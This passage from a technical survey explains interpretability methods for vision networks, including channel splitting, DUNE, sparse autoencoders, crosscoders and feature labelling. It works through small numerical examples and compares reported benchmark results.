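| Photograph | Clock input | Cauliflower input | Shared input | Original channel | Clock copy | Cauliflower copy | Shared copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 + 1 − 1 = 4 |
| Cauliflower | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 + 5 − 1 = 5 |

The copies' activations add up to the original activation as long as the network sums them before applying a ReLU, so its outputs stay the same.

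Hesse and colleagues measured the copies on photographs they had not used for the split. On average across all the polysemantic channels they found, the copies reached 114% and 125% of the original activation on their own class, and −9% and −21% on the other. This test is a little circular, because the researchers had chosen which connections to remove by how much they mattered to the other class. The method also needs class labels, and so far it has separated only two meanings at a time.

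The split did improve the optimised images. MACO's picture of channel 1660 mixed cauliflower patterns with parts of clocks, but in the pictures of the two copies these were mostly separate. Some faint cauliflower remained in the clock picture, possibly because of the shared connections.

### Splitting without labels

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, removed the need for labels and for a copy to subtract:

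1. Find the positions in a photograph collection where a unit is most active.
2. At each position, multiply every incoming weight by the activation it carries. This gives each lower unit's exact contribution before the ReLU.
3. Cluster these lists of contributions with HDBSCAN, a program that works out the number of clusters from the data.
4. Create one subunit per cluster and divide each incoming weight among the subunits. If one or more clusters clearly depend on that weight more than the rest do, their subunits share it equally. Otherwise, all the subunits share it.
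5. Add the subunits to recover the original unit.

For example, suppose the method divides an incoming weight of 0.6 among three subunits, one for each cluster. If the first two clusters depend on the weight heavily and the third hardly at all, the subunits get 0.3, 0.3 and 0. If all three depend on it about equally, they get 0.2 each. The shares always add up to 0.6, and the method divides the constant term in a similar way.

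Bağcı and colleagues worked mainly with vision transformers, but they also tested ConvNeXtV2-Base, a recent convolutional network. They compared DUNE with four kinds of sparse autoencoder. Three vision-language models, which take both images and text, acted as judges. They compared grids of the nine images that most activated each unit and chose the more coherent grid. Another score measured how well a single concept predicted a unit's activation across held-out photographs:

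| Units in ConvNeXtV2-Base | Judges' ranking | Prediction score | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 6th | 18.2 | 86.74% |
| DUNE | 4th | 18.5 | 86.74% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 1st | 29.8 | 86.70% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 2nd | 33.0 | 86.69% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 3rd | 27.5 | 86.67% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 5th | 19.1 | 86.66% |

DUNE preserved accuracy exactly, but this was a small advantage because the autoencoders lost less than a tenth of a percentage point. Its prediction score was barely better than that of the original units. DUNE scored highest on a third measure, the similarity of each unit's top 100 images, with 32.7 against 9.9 for the original units. In this network, DUNE's subunits look much more consistent in their strongest responses, but their responses across the whole range are hardly easier to predict.

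The results were better on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. DUNE's prediction score was 34.1, against 10.5 for the original neurons. Dividing the weights at random gave only 13.4, so having more units doesn't explain the improvement.

All these methods separate a unit's activation by where it came from. In the original network, the next layer receives only the total activation. If that layer distinguishes clocks from cauliflowers, it must also use other channels. A successful split is evidence about what activates a channel, but it doesn't show that the network treats the two meanings separately.

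### Learning a longer list of directions

Splitting channels one at a time can also find the same feature repeatedly, because under superposition a feature is spread over many channels. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that subunits of different neurons may represent the same concept. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by working on the whole layer at once. It has two parts:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

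x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

In a convolutional network, x is usually the list of all channels' activations at one position. The encoder turns it into f, a longer list of feature strengths, most of which should be zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x.

In the standard version, training minimises the average of

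‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on total strength. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

Take the two-neuron layer that stores cats along (1, 0), strawberries along (0, 1) and car fronts along (0.71, 0.71). A photograph of a cat and a car, each at strength 1, gives the activation (1.71, 0.71). There are two simple ways to write it:

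- 1.71 × cat + 0.71 × strawberry, with a total weight of 2.42
- 1 × cat + 1 × car, with a total weight of 2

Both reproduce the activation, so the reconstruction error can't decide between them. The penalty favours the second, which is correct.

But the penalty also makes the strengths too small. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when cat and car have strengths of about 0.97 instead of 1, because this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Many newer autoencoders, called TopK or k-sparse, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

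The preference for short descriptions can also give the wrong answer. A photograph of a cat and a strawberry gives (1, 1), which the autoencoder can describe either as cat plus strawberry, with a total weight of 2, or as a strong car, with a weight of 1.41. The penalty favours the car even though the photograph doesn't contain one. An autoencoder can therefore recover the right features only if they occur together rarely enough that the shortest description is usually the true one.

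The encoder is also limited because it must estimate the strengths in one step. In the example, the best car strength is 1.41 times the smaller of the two activations, which no single weighted sum followed by a ReLU can compute in every case. So even an autoencoder with the right directions would sometimes get the strengths wrong.

### The missing curve detectors

GoogLeNet's curve detectors are a good test for sparse autoencoders because researchers understand them well and know which orientations have no detector. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton measured how an autoencoder's features responded to curves drawn with a range of orientations and radii, the same test the original study had used on the channels. Some features closely matched known curve detectors. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to orientations that no single neuron covers.

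The matches are reassuring because the autoencoder had no information about which channels researchers had already identified. The new features need more careful interpretation, because a curve halfway between two detectors' preferred orientations may activate both a little, say at (0.5, 0.5), and an autoencoder can learn that combination as a separate feature. Orientation varies continuously, so the number of curve features may depend on how many features the researcher allows. The drawn curves show that the layer carries information about the missing orientations, but not that the network uses these features.

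*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied the TopK approach to the same network. It reports examples of cross-layer superposition, in which a feature is spread over neurons in more than one layer. An autoencoder trained on one layer could recover only part of such a feature.

### One list for several layers

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced for language models in 2024, learn one list of features for several layers. For two layers, A and B, the equations are:

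f = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b)

x̂_A = D_A f + c_A

x̂_B = D_B f + c_B

The encoder combines the activations of both layers into one list of feature strengths, and each layer has its own decoder. For example, a feature might have the direction (0.6, 0.8) in layer A and (0, 0.5, 0) in layer B. At strength 2, it adds (1.2, 1.6) to the reconstruction of layer A and (0, 1, 0) to that of layer B. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the sum of the lengths of its directions, here 1 + 0.5. This encourages a direction to shrink to zero in any layer where the feature isn't needed for the reconstruction.

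"The same feature in two layers" therefore means one entry in the list, with one strength but a separate direction in each layer. The two directions can't be compared directly because they belong to different activation spaces. Patterns that share an entry tend to occur together and can share one strength, but they don't necessarily mean the same thing. If a fur detector in one layer nearly always activates a dog detector in the next, a crosscoder may merge them into one feature and hide the step where the network uses fur as evidence for a dog. To tell whether the network carries a feature forward or computes a new one from it, a researcher still has to look at the weights or intervene.

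In GoogLeNet, layer mixed3b has a 28 × 28 grid of positions and mixed4d has a 14 × 14 grid, so the researcher also has to decide which positions in the two layers correspond.

In 2024 Gorton adapted the method to study symmetry in mixed3b. Her group crosscoders use activations from one layer for several rotated and reflected copies of each image. The copies share one list of feature strengths, but each has its own decoder. Suppose four curve detectors respond to orientations 90 degrees apart. As the image rotates in 90-degree steps, their activations change from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. A group crosscoder can represent all four detectors with a single curve feature whose direction changes at each step. A feature for circles would have the same direction at every rotation.

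This method can automatically find families like those Olah's team sorted by hand, which ordinary factorisation tends to miss. But researchers have to choose the transformations in advance, so it can't find symmetries they didn't include.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder's reconstruction is only approximate, so a clear explanation of its features may leave out something the network uses. To measure the loss, Bağcı and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. These are their results for the vision transformer DINOv2:

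| Units in DINOv2 | Judges' ranking, out of 12 | Prediction score | Network accuracy | Share of variation reproduced | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 9th | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% | n/a |
| Semi-NMF | 1st | 25.7 | 78.3% | 57% | 77% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 6th | 30.0 | 82.1% | 89% | 59% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 7th | 30.2 | 82.1% | 89% | 51% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 4th | 33.0 | 81.3% | 85% | 87% |
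| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 3rd | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90% | 78% |
| DUNE | 2nd | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% | 92% |

The judges ranked the units from semi-NMF highest, although the method reproduced only slightly more than half of the variation and lost six points of accuracy. The coherence of a unit's top images is evidently a poor guide to how much of the network an explanation covers.

The four autoencoders lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3 points here but by almost nothing in ConvNeXtV2, even though they reproduced only 74% to 85% of the variation there. So the share reproduced doesn't determine the effect on the network's answers. That effect depends on whether the missing part affects the output, as Bhusal and colleagues found with groups from matrix factorisation.

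### Different features from the same data

If the features are properties of the network, training a second autoencoder on the same activations should recover roughly the same features. To check this, Bağcı and colleagues paired the directions from two runs so that the pairs were as similar as possible, then averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. The last column of the table shows these averages.

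The Matryoshka autoencoder scored 51%, so its directions depended considerably on the random starting weights. The Archetypal autoencoder, which was designed for stability, scored 87%. DUNE's 92% isn't strictly comparable, because DUNE has no random starting weights to vary and its three runs tested only whether the clustering was consistent.

A plain autoencoder with the ordinary penalty scored 13%. Two lists of 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions would score roughly the same, so the runs had almost nothing in common. The autoencoder may have fit DINOv2 unusually poorly, since it reproduced only 48% of the variation there but 92% in another vision transformer.

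Instability between training runs undermines the idea that an autoencoder finds the single correct set of features for a layer, but individual features can still be meaningful. One run might have a single feature for dogs and another might have separate features for spaniels and huskies, and both could describe the activations well. A researcher could train several autoencoders and give more weight to features that recur, though a consistent bias in the method could also make features recur.

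An untrained network is another useful control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features even for transformers with random weights. They studied language models, but the same control would be worth running on convolutional networks.

### Overlap and interference

A list with more directions than the layer has neurons must contain some that overlap. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that the amount of overlap alone doesn't show how much two features interfere. They define the interference between features i and j as

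Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × E[fᵢfⱼ]

where the first factor is the overlap of their directions and the second is the average product of their strengths over all inputs.

Cats and car fronts have an overlap of 0.71 in the two-neuron example. If they appear together in 1% of photographs, and the product of their strengths averages 2 in those photographs, their interference is 0.71 × 0.01 × 2 ≈ 0.014. If they never appear together, their interference is zero despite the overlap. Frequent weak combinations can produce the same interference as rare strong ones, so Costa and Tolooshams also report frequency and strength separately.

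In experiments on a small language model, autoencoders with tightly constrained encoders mainly reduced the overlap between features that were active together, while those with less constrained encoders left more of this overlap in place. Experiments with handwritten digits showed similar patterns, but none tested a convolutional image classifier.

The measure covers only interference within the reconstruction. It doesn't count the false readings that arise when an absent feature is read out in a later layer, such as the car reading of 0.71 that a cat produces on its own. Low interference by this measure therefore doesn't guarantee that the network can separate the features.

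### Changing a feature and watching the output

Suppressing a feature tests whether the network uses it, as removing a channel does. Bağcı and colleagues did this in LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model that writes captions. They used 2,955 pairs, each made up of an image and an object mentioned in its caption. For each pair, they found the features that supported a "yes" to a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?", then suppressed those features and checked the new caption.

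Setting all the supporting DUNE subunits to zero removed the target object from 69% of captions and kept 56% of the other objects. Doing the same with the original neurons removed only 19% of the target objects and kept 78% of the others. The autoencoder worked best when some of its features were pushed to negative values, which removed 53% of the target objects and kept 60% of the others. DUNE offered the best compromise, but even its best setting lost nearly half of the objects that should have stayed.

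Part of an autoencoder's effect can come from its reconstruction error. When the Archetypal autoencoder's reconstruction was used with no feature suppressed, the share of other objects that were kept fell from 97% to 80%. It would be wrong to attribute this loss to a particular feature.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, avoids the problem when editing an image generator by subtracting only the chosen features' contribution from the real activation. If the real activation is (5, 2), the reconstruction is (4.5, 2), and the feature to remove contributes (1, 0), this gives (4, 2), whereas replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction would give (3.5, 2). Baker also notes that later parts of the network can restore a concept after it is removed from one layer, so a test of the removal has to use the final output.

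### Putting names to the features

Learned features come without labels, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. They mostly use the same methods as for neurons, either collecting the images that activate the feature most or optimising an image to activate it.

Researchers optimising an image for a feature must choose whether to maximise the feature's strength, which depends on the encoder, or the activation along its direction in the decoder. In the two-neuron example, the best cat strength for most inputs is the first activation minus the second. Maximising that strength favours an image with a cat and nothing that activates the second neuron. Maximising the activation along the cat direction, (1, 0), ignores the second neuron. The first image shows what turns the feature on, and the second shows what produces the pattern that the feature adds to the layer.

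Autoencoders produce so many features that the labels are harder to check. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 8,192 features each on the vision transformers inside two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They had each model label the features from the five images that activated them most. They also tried an intervention in which they gave the model a blank white image, added the feature's direction at every position, and prompted the model to describe the result.

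The top images caused the familiar confusion between a feature and its surroundings. For one feature, they produced a label about a bird perched on a branch among blossoms, while the intervention produced one about thin branches with berries. The researchers then examined the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most. In InternVL3, 125 features that the intervention had labelled as background got labels about animals when the model was shown the top images with the active regions highlighted. Hiding the inactive regions reduced this to 19. The 300 features were not a random sample, so the counts don't show how common the mistake is overall.

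Ferrando and colleagues scored each label by generating images from it and checking how often they activated the feature more than randomly chosen photographs did. For Gemma 3, labels from the intervention alone succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 79% for labels from highlighted top images and 84% for the two methods combined. A weakness of the intervention is that adding a direction everywhere in a blank image may create activations that no photograph produces.

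The doubts about pictures of neurons, whether optimised images or top photographs, also apply to learned features. Agreement between methods can at least help researchers decide which labels to check first. When Ferrando and colleagues kept only the top-image labels that resembled those from the intervention, the labels they kept scored better on most measures.
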